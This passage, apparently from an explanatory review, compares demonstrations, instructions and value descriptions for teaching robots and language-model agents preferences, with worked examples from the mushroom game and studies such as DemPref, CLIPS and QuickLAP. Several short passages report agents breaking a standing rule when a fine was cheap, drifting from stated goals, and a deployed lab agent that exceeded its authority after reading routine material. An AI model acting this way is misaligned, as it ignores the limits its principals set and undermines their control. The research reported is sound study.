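Only the improvement with the organised demonstration was statistically significant, and it came from six tasks. The agents did no worse on any task they had passed with the request alone. Demonstrations didn't help when the task description was already precise. They seem to have helped by filling gaps in the request, which a longer request might also have done.

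The form of a demonstration also affects how well robots perform. *StellaVLA* (2026) gave a robot control model either images of a similar task or a written account of its steps and movements. Both required someone to perform the task first. In familiar conditions, the model did slightly better with images, succeeding 98.4 per cent of the time against 97.3 per cent with text. When conditions changed, it did substantially worse with images than with text, apparently because it had relied on details of how the scene looked.

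Examples can also help for reasons that have little to do with what the person wants. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) used a language model to turn help-desk requests into formal rules about who may access what. Including one example in the prompt significantly improved accuracy, but adding more didn't help further, probably because the example mostly taught the model what format to use. If Ruth pastes one of her old shopping lists into a prompt, the model may learn that she writes the quantity first but miss that she never buys instant coffee.

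The choice of examples also matters. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026) compared examples that identify a task with ambiguous ones. If the task is to name a company's founder, for instance, a company whose founder still runs it is an ambiguous example, because the task could equally be to name the chief executive. In prompts with two, four or eight examples, the identifying ones consistently led to more correct answers. The gap generally widened with more examples, so adding ambiguous ones is a poor substitute for choosing better ones. A person choosing examples has to think of the other tasks they might suggest, which is much like the work of writing a clear instruction.

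### Teaching a system one's own preferences

In the games, researchers told the teachers what to teach. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked people to convey their own preferences instead. Each of 37 participants, none of them programmers, imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted many comments. They first marked each of 100 real comments "keep" or "remove". They then had 15 minutes with each of three systems to build a filter that would make the same choices.

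With one system, people labelled more comments, which amounts to demonstrating how they would moderate the channel. With another, they wrote keyword rules. With the third, they described unwanted comments to a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and could add examples.

The written descriptions caught the largest share of unwanted comments, 20.5 percentage points more than labelling and 23.2 points more than rules. Participants wanted to remove an average of 35 of their 100 test comments, so a description caught about seven more of them than labelling did. But overall accuracy was almost the same for all three systems, so the descriptions must also have removed roughly seven more comments that people wanted to keep. The better filter therefore depends on whether a person is bothered more by seeing unwanted comments or by losing wanted ones.

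The comparison also reflects a difference between the systems used, not only the difference between showing and telling. The labels trained a much simpler program than GPT-4, one far less able to interpret comments. They might have worked better if GPT-4 had received them.

Descriptions reached 95 per cent of their best overall score within about five minutes, but participants then found them hard to improve. The model tended to interpret words such as "harmful" more broadly than they did. One participant couldn't get it to distinguish calling someone a fool from a serious attack on their character. Several people went back to showing, pasting in comments the filter had got wrong. This didn't always work. One complained that the filter kept a comment she had given it as an example of what to remove.

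Participants found labelling less demanding and less frustrating than the other two methods. It suited people who knew what they disliked when they saw it but couldn't define it. Those with a clear general preference found it tedious, because they had to make dozens of small decisions to convey something they could have said in a sentence. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find enough of them to label. Ruth would have the same difficulty demonstrating what to do about a leaking coffee machine if hers didn't leak. Participants showed no significant preference when asked which system they would use in real life.

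In research on writing assistants, Shaikh and colleagues' *Show, Don't Tell* (2024) proposed aligning language models with feedback that users demonstrate. In the same year, Gao and colleagues had a model learn from the changes that people made to its drafts. According to *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), their best method retrieved past edits from similar tasks and put the preferences behind them into words before writing the next draft. Users could therefore convey their preferences by editing, without having to describe them.

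Later work has found a problem with relying on edits. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people edit a language model's drafts for writing tasks where personal style mattered to them. Editing brought the drafts closer to how participants wrote unaided, but the results were still closer to the model's style than to their own. Participants often felt that the edited text represented them anyway. People choose edits in response to a particular draft and stop when it seems good enough, so a system that treated everything they left alone as something they liked would learn too little about their style.

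Samples of a person's own writing avoid this problem, but models don't fully learn from them either. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a few examples in the prompt helped language models imitate ordinary people's writing, but the models still struggled to reproduce personal styles, especially in informal writing. Style is easier to show than to describe, but the model also has to be able to learn it from the examples.

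Newer models may depend less on someone explaining what past behaviour means. *APeB* (2026) gave three models a record of a user's past behaviour and counted how often each model's first choice was the item the user wanted. It then replaced the record with a written list of preferences that GPT-5.2 had extracted from that behaviour.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 |
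|---|---|---|---|
| The user's past behaviour | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.4% |
| The written list of preferences | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

The written preferences slightly helped the first two models but not GPT-5.2. The gains were six to ten more correct choices out of 500. Since GPT-5.2 wrote the lists, the other models may simply have benefited from its better reading of the history. The users didn't state these preferences themselves, so we can't tell from this test whether asking them would have worked better. Increasing the number of past records from 60 to 240 brought no improvement.

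*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the preferences people state are often highly informative but usually few. Ruth may seldom tell a system what she likes, but she gives it evidence every time she opens a cupboard.

### What each method costs the person

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, compare what different teaching methods require of the teacher. A person giving a demonstration has to perform the task, or control the robot while it does so, and concentrate throughout. Giving instructions only requires her to communicate, but they can be hard to write in advance because she has to anticipate different situations and know what the robot can sense and do.

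| | Demonstration | Instructions in advance | Instructions at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Doing the whole task | Working out and stating the rules | Saying what to do next |
| Skill | Ability to do the task or control the robot | Knowledge of the task, the setting and the robot | Knowledge of the next action |
| Timing | Continuous attention | Any time before the rules apply | Attention at each point where the robot needs help |
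| Control of the action | The person | The robot | The robot |

Whether a request saves time depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. If Ruth is going to make coffee anyway, letting the robot watch takes no extra time. But if the robot could already have made it, she spends five minutes on a demonstration when a two-second request would have been enough. Najar and Chetouani point out that someone with limited mobility may be unable to perform a task or move a robot's arm but still be able to say what she wants. Demonstration works better for fast physical tasks, since an instruction may arrive too late. For example, the robot may spill the milk before Ruth has finished saying "tilt the jug back a little".

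Demonstration and chat also divide the effort differently. In the second of the 2023 experiments, the intermediate rule seemed easy to those who demonstrated it and hard to those who learned it from them. With chat, Sumers and colleagues found that teachers and learners agreed about the difficulty, which depended on whether both could see the features. A machine can work without getting tired, which makes demonstration more attractive than it would be between two people. But extra effort by the machine won't recover information that Ruth's behaviour never revealed.

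Combining telling and showing takes more of the person's time. In *CIVIL* (2025), a study of a robot arm, people could add spoken explanations and physical markers to their demonstrations. Participants reported that these additions fitted easily into their teaching, but the time spent on them could have gone towards demonstrating the task again.

Control matters most when the robot misunderstands. If Ruth guides the robot's arm, the arm makes the movement she chose, whatever the robot infers from it, but if she makes a request, the robot immediately acts on its own interpretation. A robot that treats "get me a coffee" as an overriding goal can do damage on its first errand, whereas one that is still learning from her demonstrations can't do so until it starts to work alone. By then Ruth may have had a chance to test it. Demonstrating only postpones the risk, though, because the robot may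 still learn the wrong goal.

### From small games to open-ended work

The finding that telling works better than showing for complicated rules is the best supported of these, since it appeared both with people and with neural networks that invented their own symbols. Telling should help most when the rule must cover cases that the person can't produce on demand. The case for showing is strongest for physical skills and for distinctions that the learner has no word for. People commonly teach dance, music, cooking and surgery by demonstration, even though each field has a large vocabulary.

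The advantage won't be the same size outside these games, where a handful of features determined everything, the values stayed the same, and the learner couldn't ask questions. A current language model has a far larger vocabulary than any of the games required, which should favour telling. The participants who tried to explain "harmful" to GPT-4 found that a shared vocabulary wasn't enough, though newer models may interpret the words better.

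A demonstration can also be hard to interpret outside a game. *Just Like This* (2026) argues that future AI agents should accept demonstrations as a form of instruction, and gives the example of someone moving a hand in an arc. The movement could specify a path, how far something should open, or only a speed, so the person has to say which. The paper leaves open how well this form of instruction would work across different models and tasks.

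The more serious difference is that the teachers in the games knew the whole rule, so a good sentence could tell the learner everything that mattered. Ruth can say how she takes her milk, but she can't list everything she would mind the robot doing while fetching it. Her ordinary behaviour can reveal some of those things.

The experiments show which method conveys a known rule more accurately, but not which one leads a machine to do less harm when the person has left something out. A learner in the games could lose points but couldn't damage anything that the teacher cared about and hadn't mentioned.

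## When should a person give instructions, and when describe what matters?

To tell the robot which coffee to buy, Ruth can give an instruction ("Take the red packet") or a description ("I like dark roasts"). Which works better depends on how long the robot will shop without her. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues modelled this choice and tested the model on people in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022).

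### The mushroom game

In their game, a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the points for its colour and its texture.

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red (0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The reward for mushroom a is R(a) = w · φ(a), where φ(a) lists the mushroom's features and w lists the points for each feature. Only the guide knows w. The tourist picks one mushroom from each patch. A patch contains three of nine kinds, so there are 84 possible patches. The guide sees only the first patch and can send only one message.

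An instruction names a mushroom, as in "Take the spotted red one." A tourist who interprets it literally takes that kind whenever it is available and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, as in "Green is +2." A literal tourist treats every other feature as worth zero on average and usually picks the mushroom with the highest estimated value. The tourist's occasional mistakes follow the noisy-rationality formula.

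The *horizon*, H, is the number of patches in which the tourist will choose on the strength of this one message. The guide wants the message that scores highest on

(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a later patch

At H = 1, only the patch in front of her counts. At H = 4, the tourist will visit three more patches without her, so those three patches get three quarters of the weight.

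The horizon is a measure of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists several others, which rate an agent by its performance on tasks, by its role or by the role left to the user. The horizon is closest to the last of these, since it counts the decisions made without the person's input. A highly capable robot that waits to hear from Ruth before every purchase still has a horizon of one. The horizon doesn't measure how much is at stake in each decision, though, so ten choices of biscuit count for more than one choice of surgeon, even though they matter less.

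### The same patch at two horizons

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. The model's formulas give these results for an instruction and three true descriptions.

| Message | Reward in this patch (score at H = 1) | Average reward in a later patch | Score at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
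| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.79 |

At H = 1 the instruction does better, because it leads the tourist to the best mushroom. The description "Green is +2" is useless in this patch, which has nothing green, so the tourist picks at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. At H = 4 the description does better, because 64 of the 84 patches have at least one green mushroom. Only a third contain a spotted red one, and some of those also contain something better.

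The change is gradual. At H = 2 the guide's best choice is to say that spotted is +1, and at H = 3 it is, narrowly, to say that blue is −2. Sumers and colleagues found a similar progression in their example, where the simulated guide began with the spotted red mushroom, then moved to the blue feature, and finally described green, which was irrelevant to the patch she could see.

A guide who can only give instructions earns an average of 1.75 across all 84 first patches at H = 1, the maximum possible. Descriptions do nearly as well because, with only three mushrooms to choose from, one feature is often enough to identify the best. The advantage of instructions grows with the number of mushrooms in a patch. Over long horizons, though, instructions do much worse than descriptions. The best instruction for unseen patches, "Take the spotted green one", averages only 0.75 on them, compared with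 1.28 for "Green is +2".

Part of that gap comes from the model's definition of a literal tourist as one who picks blindly when the mushroom named in an instruction isn't there. A person told to take the spotted red mushroom would look for a similar one instead, so a better listener could get more out of the same instruction.

### Working out how far ahead the speaker was thinking

Sumers and colleagues model the tourist as interpreting the message pragmatically, using the Rational Speech Acts approach described earlier. The tourist infers which values of w would have led a helpful guide to say this in this patch. That inference depends on the guide's horizon, which the tourist may not know.

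A wrong guess about the horizon can lead to bad choices. Suppose a tourist hears "Take the spotted red one" and assumes that the guide was thinking four patches ahead. He will infer that spotted red is among the best kinds, because she expected the message to be useful in later patches too. He may then pass up a solid green mushroom, which is worth twice as much. If he assumes that she was thinking only of this patch, he learns only that spotted red was better than the two mushrooms beside it. That conclusion is safer here, but he will learn too little if the guide was thinking ahead.

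The researchers' solution is to infer the horizon and the values together:

P(w | message, patch) ∝ P(w) · Σ P(message | w, patch, H) · P(H)

The sum runs over six possible horizons from 1 to 10, which the listener initially considers equally likely. This works because the kind of message is evidence about the horizon. For example, a guide who chooses among the four messages in the table with β at 3 gives the instruction 64 per cent of the time at H = 1, but only 13 per cent of the time at H = 4. A listener who started with even odds between those two horizons and heard the instruction would put the probability of H = 1 at 84 per cent. If he heard "Green is +2" instead, he would put the probability of H = 4 at 99 per cent. A real listener doesn't know the values behind the table, so he has to repeat the calculation for every set of values the guide might have in mind.

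The listener therefore draws a narrow conclusion from an instruction and a broad one from a description, without deciding in advance how far to generalise. Milli and Dragan had warned that the worst mismatch comes from assuming a person is teaching when she is only acting. Here the listener doesn't have to assume either, because the form of the message helps him tell which she is doing.

### What people did

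The researchers recruited 119 people online to play the guide. Each participant learned the points for every feature, passed a quiz on them and advised 28 tourists, who would each visit one, two or four patches. Participants chose an instruction or a description from drop-down menus and never found out how the tourists fared. Because there were more possible descriptions than instructions, the researchers removed descriptions that mentioned red, solid or the value 0, leaving 16 descriptions and nine instructions. They also shuffled which colours and textures were valuable, in case people noticed colour more than texture.

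After excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks, the researchers had 99 participants and 2,772 messages, of which 1,203 were instructions and 1,569 were descriptions. Nearly everyone used both kinds, 96 of the 99 according to the main text and 93 according to the appendix, which lists three people who only instructed and three who only described. People favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when there were more. The shift was large from one patch to two and small from two to four.

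Sumers and colleagues then gave each message to several artificial listeners and measured their future reward and regret. *Future reward* is the average value of the mushroom a listener would pick across all 84 patches. *Regret* is the total reward a listener loses by not making the best choice every time. For example, taking a mushroom worth 1 when one worth 3 was available adds 2. To measure regret, the researchers let each listener learn by trial and error for 25 choices, starting from what the message had taught it. At each choice, the listener drew one plausible set of values from its beliefs, picked the best mushroom under those values, saw a noisy reward and updated its beliefs.

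| How the listener interpreted the message | Future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No message | | 12.14 |
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assuming H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assuming H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Inferring H | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Knowing the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |

Picking at random earns 0 on average and perfect knowledge earns 1.75, so one well-interpreted message gave slightly more than half the benefit of perfect knowledge. It also cut regret by up to 22 per cent, in a setting where trial and error was fairly easy. A learner choosing real mushrooms may not get 25 tries, and the researchers point out that advice would be worth more where individual learning is harder.

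Surprisingly, the listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better on future reward than the one that knew it. The researchers attribute this to participants not following the theory perfectly, even when they could see the itinerary. Someone instructing a tourist with four patches to visit may be thinking only about the first. A listener that infers the horizon from the message will pick this up, but one that relies on the itinerary won't. The listener that knew the horizon did better on regret, probably because the other was left with more uncertainty. Both differences were small, though statistically significant.

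The pragmatic reading raised the average future reward from instructions by 0.42 but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. On these figures, a listener that read instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.98, higher than any listener in the table.

The loss on descriptions arose because people were more honest than the model assumed. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should exaggerate. In the patch above, "Spotted is +1" leads a literal tourist to the spotted mushroom 91 per cent of the time, and the false "Spotted is +2" does so more than 99 per cent of the time. The pragmatic listener model therefore allows for the possibility that a stated +1 might really be some other number. But participants nearly always gave the true value, so this allowance only did harm. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth to the model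 of the speaker.

In the trial-and-error test, the learner that followed instructions literally did well at first and then stopped improving. Of the instructions people gave, 57 per cent named something other than the best kind of mushroom, usually because the best kind wasn't in the patch. A literal learner told to take solid green mushrooms keeps taking them even after it has good evidence that spotted green ones are worth more. This is a small version of the overriding goal, since the learner applies an instruction that was right for one patch to all of them.

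The game leaves out much of what makes real requests hard. The guide picks a single message from a menu and can't say "Take the spotted red one, and avoid anything blue." Both sides know exactly what every word means. Each choice stands alone, so the listener never has to plan a sequence of actions. The guides had also just memorised every value, whereas Ruth could not put a number on how much she dislikes striped packaging. The researchers expect instructions to remain the better choice in some cases, such as when what a person wants depends on what has already happened and not just on the features of the current options.

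### Rules, goals and values for language-model agents

For today's agents, the model predicts that people should name actions when they supervise closely and explain what matters when they leave an agent to work alone. Studies from 2025 and 2026 can't show whether descriptions do become more useful relative to instructions as the horizon grows, because they mostly test goals and rules, not descriptions of value like those in the mushroom game.

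People's habits contradict the prediction. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals with long experience of AI tools to plan a project lasting several months. Each wrote one version for a human colleague and one for an AI. Both versions covered the same period, but the AI version was about twice as long (346 words against 175) and far more prescriptive. It contained templates, lists of sources and steps to carry out, while the version for a colleague gave a goal and the reasons for it. Participants thought that an AI would follow a request literally and miss its intent, and one expected it to "steamroll right ahead".

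This may be sensible, because a description helps only if the agent can work out what follows from it, and participants doubted that it could. Many also told the AI to stop and report, in one case at least once a day. Each stop shortens the horizon, and instructions are the right choice over a short horizon even in the mushroom model. The study shows only what people believe about AI, because nobody ran the plans to see which kind works.

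Detailed requests worked better than brief ones in one test on short tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave an agent the same 12 office tasks with either a brief prompt or one that specified file paths and formats. The agent passed 34 of 49 checkpoints with the detailed prompts and 24 with the brief ones. Each task took about a dozen steps, so the result fits the prediction for short horizons. It doesn't test descriptions, because the brief prompts left out details without adding what mattered to the user.

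The kind of detail matters too. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents doing operations work on live software mostly went wrong when the request didn't make clear which system to act on. They coped with vague wording about the purpose if only one system could be meant. Naming the target is the part of an instruction that a description of values can't replace. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises people who write test tasks to state the end result and leave the steps to the agent. This advice is closer to the prediction for autonomous work, but it is based on experience and suits benchmarks, where somebody has already worked out how to check the result.

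Much of what people write for coding agents is standing rules, like "Never take blue ones". Unlike an instruction for one action, a standing rule covers many future choices, but unlike a description of value, it doesn't specify how bad blue is. Such rules work well. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), two models added code to a program whose existing examples all followed the opposite convention to the one the researchers wanted. The models adopted the new convention in 59 of 60 trials with a written rule, in 38 with only a code example, and in none with no guidance.

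In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied the files in which developers leave such rules for agents. The agents followed the instructions in the files well, but the general overviews of the code didn't help. Adding the files did not significantly increase the number of tasks the agents solved, and it raised costs by more than 20 per cent on average. However, the overviews described the code rather than what the developers cared about, so their failure is weak evidence about whether stating preferences helps.

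*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between commanding and informing. Twelve models played a purchasing assistant that had to choose a supplier. The cheapest offer was 2,800 dollars, and the cheapest from a supplier with an environmental certificate was 5,200. When the assistant's standing instructions said that a regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the models complied every time and the other two in 96 and 83 per cent of trials. When the instructions said only that a regulation covered such purchases, compliance ranged from 19 to 100 per cent and averaged about 70. The second wording, as given in the paper, doesn't mention certificates, so some of the drop may be due to missing information rather than a weaker tone.

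The researchers also tested keeping the command but adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent in Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. The fine equals the extra cost of the certified supplier, and the expected fine is far lower because an audit is unlikely, so breaking the rule was the correct choice if only costs counted. Describing how bad something is invites the listener to weigh it against other things. Ruth wants this when she says she prefers dark roasts, because a good light roast at half the price may be fine. If she wants the robot never to take the neighbour's milk, she should forbid it without mentioning the price of the milk.

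Values stated without weights cause a different problem. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a university lab's agent that exceeded its authority after reading routine material. Its guidelines were to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking. No rule covered installing software or changing the system. Both principles were sensible, but the agent had no guidance on which should take priority. In the mushroom game, by contrast, each description comes with a number, so a listener who hears two can add the numbers up.

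On long tasks, an agent also has to keep acting on what it was told, which the mushroom model assumes it will do. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that agents strayed further from their stated goal after more preparatory work, and that stating the goal more forcefully helped. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents held to some stated priorities much better than to others, and one likely cause was the build-up of earlier work in the agent's context. So a good description matters more on longer tasks, but the agent is also less likely to stick to it.

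Agents often understand what a user wants but fail to do it. In *ICLWorld* (2026), agents learned a user's rule from a video and answered a question about it before they acted. GPT-6 Astra identified the rule correctly at least 97 per cent of the time, but in 53 to 69 per cent of cases agents identified the rule and then failed to carry it out. If that holds for descriptions, a clearer description of what matters would not fix most of the failures.

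A person's description of what they want may also become outdated. *HorizonBench* (2026) gave 25 models months of conversation in which a user's preferences changed because of events in the user's life. All of them chose the outdated preference more often than random error would explain, even when the user had expressed it shortly before the test. Suppose Ruth tells the robot that she likes strong coffee, then mentions in June that her doctor is worried about her heart. A robot that relies on her description will keep making strong coffee, because she never withdrew it. The mushroom model doesn't include this problem, since green is always worth two points. Over a job that lasts months, Ruth would have to update her descriptions occasionally, or the robot would have to notice when they were out of date.

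## What is gained by combining demonstrations, requests and questions?

A demonstration and a request are usually ambiguous in different ways, so a system that receives both can rule out more possibilities than it could with either one alone. Suppose Ruth puts the kettle on and says "coffee". Putting the kettle on suggests she wants instant coffee or tea, because her espresso machine heats its own water. "Coffee" could mean instant coffee or espresso, so only instant coffee fits both what she did and what she said.

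Since the common formula gives every signal a probability, the robot can combine signals by multiplying their probabilities. Say Ruth puts the kettle on eight times in ten if she prefers instant coffee or tea, and once in ten if she prefers espresso. As worked out earlier, she says "coffee" with probability 0.73 if she prefers either kind of coffee and 0.12 if she prefers tea.

| What the robot observes | Instant coffee | Espresso | Tea |
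|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| The word "coffee" | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Multiplying assumes that what Ruth says doesn't depend on what she has just done, but it often does. If she has already put the kettle on, she may not bother to say "instant" because she expects the robot to have noticed. A robot that allows for this can be even more certain of what she wants.

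Ruth's behaviour shows how she balances several wants at once, but not which parts of it are intentional. She can say which part matters, but she seldom says how much. The robot may have to ask about situations she has neither encountered nor thought to mention.

### Demonstrations followed by comparisons

One way to ask about preferences is to show a person two movements and let her choose the better one. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) combines such comparisons with demonstrations in a method called DemPref. Demonstrating is hard when it means steering a robot arm by remote control, and people may not want a robot to act as they do. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted self-driving cars to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves. Comparisons avoid both problems, but each answer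 conveys at most one bit.

DemPref works as follows.

1. The person steers the robot through the task at least once.
2. The robot considers every possible set of weights for features such as distance from the goal and height above the table. It uses the noisy-rationality formula to work out how well each set explains the demonstration.
3. It generates two new movements, looking for a pair that will rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible whichever one she picks.
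4. She picks one, the robot revises its beliefs, and the last two steps repeat.

In a refined version of the method, the robot shows the user her original demonstration beside the two new movements and asks her to rank all three. Her favourite replaces the demonstration in the next round. In simulations, this helped most when the first demonstration was poor.

With one demonstration and ten comparisons, the simulated learner did as well as it did with 30 comparisons alone on a driving task, 35 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on reaching with a robot arm. Adding demonstrations didn't always help, though. On the reaching task, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the poorer quality of demonstrations on that task. Several poor demonstrations can lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which then takes more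 comparisons to correct.

Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a box. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In tests with new layouts, participants judged that the arm did the task better after the combined training, and they preferred that version for future use. The arm trained only on demonstrations often didn't move toward the goal. In several cases it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the box, which was closer to the arm in one of the test layouts.

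Participants didn't find the combination significantly easier, and several complained that the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison. Nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the evidence for starting with a demonstration comes from the simulations.

### Why the order matters

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) set out to prove that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions. They argue that a demonstration conveys the same amount of information whenever it comes, but that a robot that has already seen it can choose better questions.

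Suppose Ruth might want coffee or tea, with or without milk, and all four combinations are equally likely. The robot may ask her one question, and it will watch her make one drink from a corner where it can see which jar she uses but not whether she adds milk. If it watches first, it learns which drink she wants and then asks about the milk, so it learns both. If it asks first, "Coffee or tea?" and "Milk or no milk?" would each give it one bit, so it has no reason to prefer the second. If it happens to ask about the drink, it will learn nothing new from the demonstration and won't find out about the milk.

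The theorem assumes that people follow the noisy-rationality formula and that answering questions doesn't change how they demonstrate. The second assumption seems doubtful, because a good question shows a person what the robot hasn't understood. After hearing "Do you take milk?", Ruth might hold up the milk where the robot can see it.

The proof also runs into difficulty when the robot asks several questions, because the robot picks each one for what it will learn next, without planning the whole series. A single question chosen after watching a demonstration must be at least as good as the one the robot would have chosen before. This doesn't automatically hold for a series, since picking the best next question each time can lead to a worse set overall. Bıyık and colleagues note that they have no guarantee of how close their step-by-step choices come to the best possible series. Demonstrating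 first still looks like a sensible default, especially when the person was going to do the task anyway.

The same paper corrects a fault in how DemPref originally chose its comparisons. The original method selects for questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this standard, no question is better than asking someone to choose between two identical movements. Asking a passenger whether her car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour is a less extreme example, since she can't predict her answer any more than the robot can.

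Their replacement subtracts the person's uncertainty from the robot's:

information from a question = H(answer) − average H(answer | what she wants)

Here H is entropy in bits. With two identical cups of coffee, the robot has one bit of uncertainty about which Ruth will choose, but so would Ruth, so the question provides no information. With coffee and tea, the robot may be just as uncertain, but if Ruth knows what she wants, the second term is zero and the question provides one bit. Easy questions therefore score higher without a separate rule to favour them.

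### Words that depend on what the person is doing

People often talk while they act, and much of what they say makes sense only in that context. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but the plates show that she wants three of each.

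Their assistant, CLIPS, interprets her in four steps.

1. For each goal she might have, it works out a joint plan, covering what she would do and what she would expect the assistant to do.
2. It calculates how likely her actions would be under each plan, again using noisy rationality.
3. It assumes that anything she says mentions a few important steps of the plan. A language model estimates how likely her exact words would be as a way of mentioning those steps.
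4. It multiplies these probabilities to get its beliefs about her goal, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain likely.

The assistant must leave its own behaviour out of this calculation. If it treated both players' actions as evidence of the plan, it might conclude from its own standing still that the other player wanted something it couldn't help with.

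Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles, in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 household problems. They measured the average probability each method assigned to the person's true goal.

| What the assistant used | Puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Words | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.63 |

A hundred people each judged 15 of the puzzles and scored 0.67 on average. In some puzzles several goals fitted the evidence equally well, so nobody could have scored 1. Better guesses also led to better help. Reaching the goal took 26 per cent more steps with words alone, 68 per cent more with actions alone, and about 55 per cent more with an assistant that followed the instruction literally. When a player asked for a red key but needed two, the literal assistant fetched one, while CLIPS fetched both.

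CLIPS could also help without knowing the player's goal. In one puzzle with two red doors, a player asked it to unlock a red door. It chose the one that led to both of the gems she might have wanted.

The researchers wrote ambiguous instructions into the problems, so the results show how much context can help when instructions are ambiguous, but not how often that happens. The human was simulated and had one goal from a short list. CLIPS checks every goal on the list, which would take too long in a real kitchen, and it would assign zero probability to any goal missing from the list. It also cannot ask questions. Its rule for choosing actions compares their costs under each goal but assigns no value to finding out which goal is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left that to future work.

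### Corrections that come with an explanation

Words can also explain an action. Suppose the robot is carrying Ruth's coffee past her laptop and she pushes its arm away. The push also moves the cup closer to the edge of the table, so the robot might conclude that she likes cups near edges. If she says "Mind the laptop!" as she pushes, the robot has less reason to draw that conclusion.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, developed a way of combining a physical correction with the remark that accompanies it. One language model decides which features the remark is about. Another estimates how far the remark should change the weight of each feature, and how clearly it calls for that change. The robot then updates each weight separately:

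new weight = old weight + [σ² / (Λσ² + 1)] × push + [1 / (Λσ² + 1)] × words

"Push" is how much the correction changed that feature, and "words" is the change in weight that the remark suggests. Λ (lambda) is how strongly the robot resists changing the old weight, and is small for features the remark is about and large for the others. σ² (sigma squared) is larger when the remark is vaguer. With illustrative values, the push and the words count as follows.

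| Ruth's remark | Λ | σ² | Multiplier for the push | Multiplier for the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly names the feature | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Might refer to the feature | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Is about something else | 100 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When a person pushes the robot and says "Mind the laptop!", the robot changes the weight it puts on the laptop mostly as the words suggest, and its view of table edges hardly changes. If she says only "Careful!", the robot relies more on the push.

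In simulated driving past a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with corrections alone and 0.08 with corrections and remarks. But a version that updated the weights only from the remarks did about as well as the full method in most simulations, and also when 12 expert users corrected a robot arm. Its language models still received a description of what the correction had changed, so they interpreted the remarks in light of the correction.

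The combination learned weights with significantly less error than either the words-only version or corrections alone when 15 non-experts used a steering wheel to correct a simulated car. Participants also preferred it to both. Abi Nader and colleagues explain that these drivers were less likely to name the features the car could learn about. For example, drivers would say "move to the right lane" when the car needed to know how they felt about cones. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another called a cone a "coin". The system coped with both, although the study didn't systematically measure how well it handled contradictions.

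Participants found the combined system easier to understand than corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use. The system took roughly three to six seconds to record, transcribe and interpret each remark, so it can use Ruth's shout to improve the robot's next pour, but it can't respond in time to save the milk.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses words to interpret complete demonstrations. A language model infers from an instruction which details of the scene matter, and training then discourages the learned reward from depending on the other details. If Ruth demonstrates how to carry a cup and adds "Keep it away from the laptop", the robot should learn to ignore the fruit bowl, even if she happened to pass it on the left every time. When an instruction is vague, the language model uses the demonstrations to clarify it.

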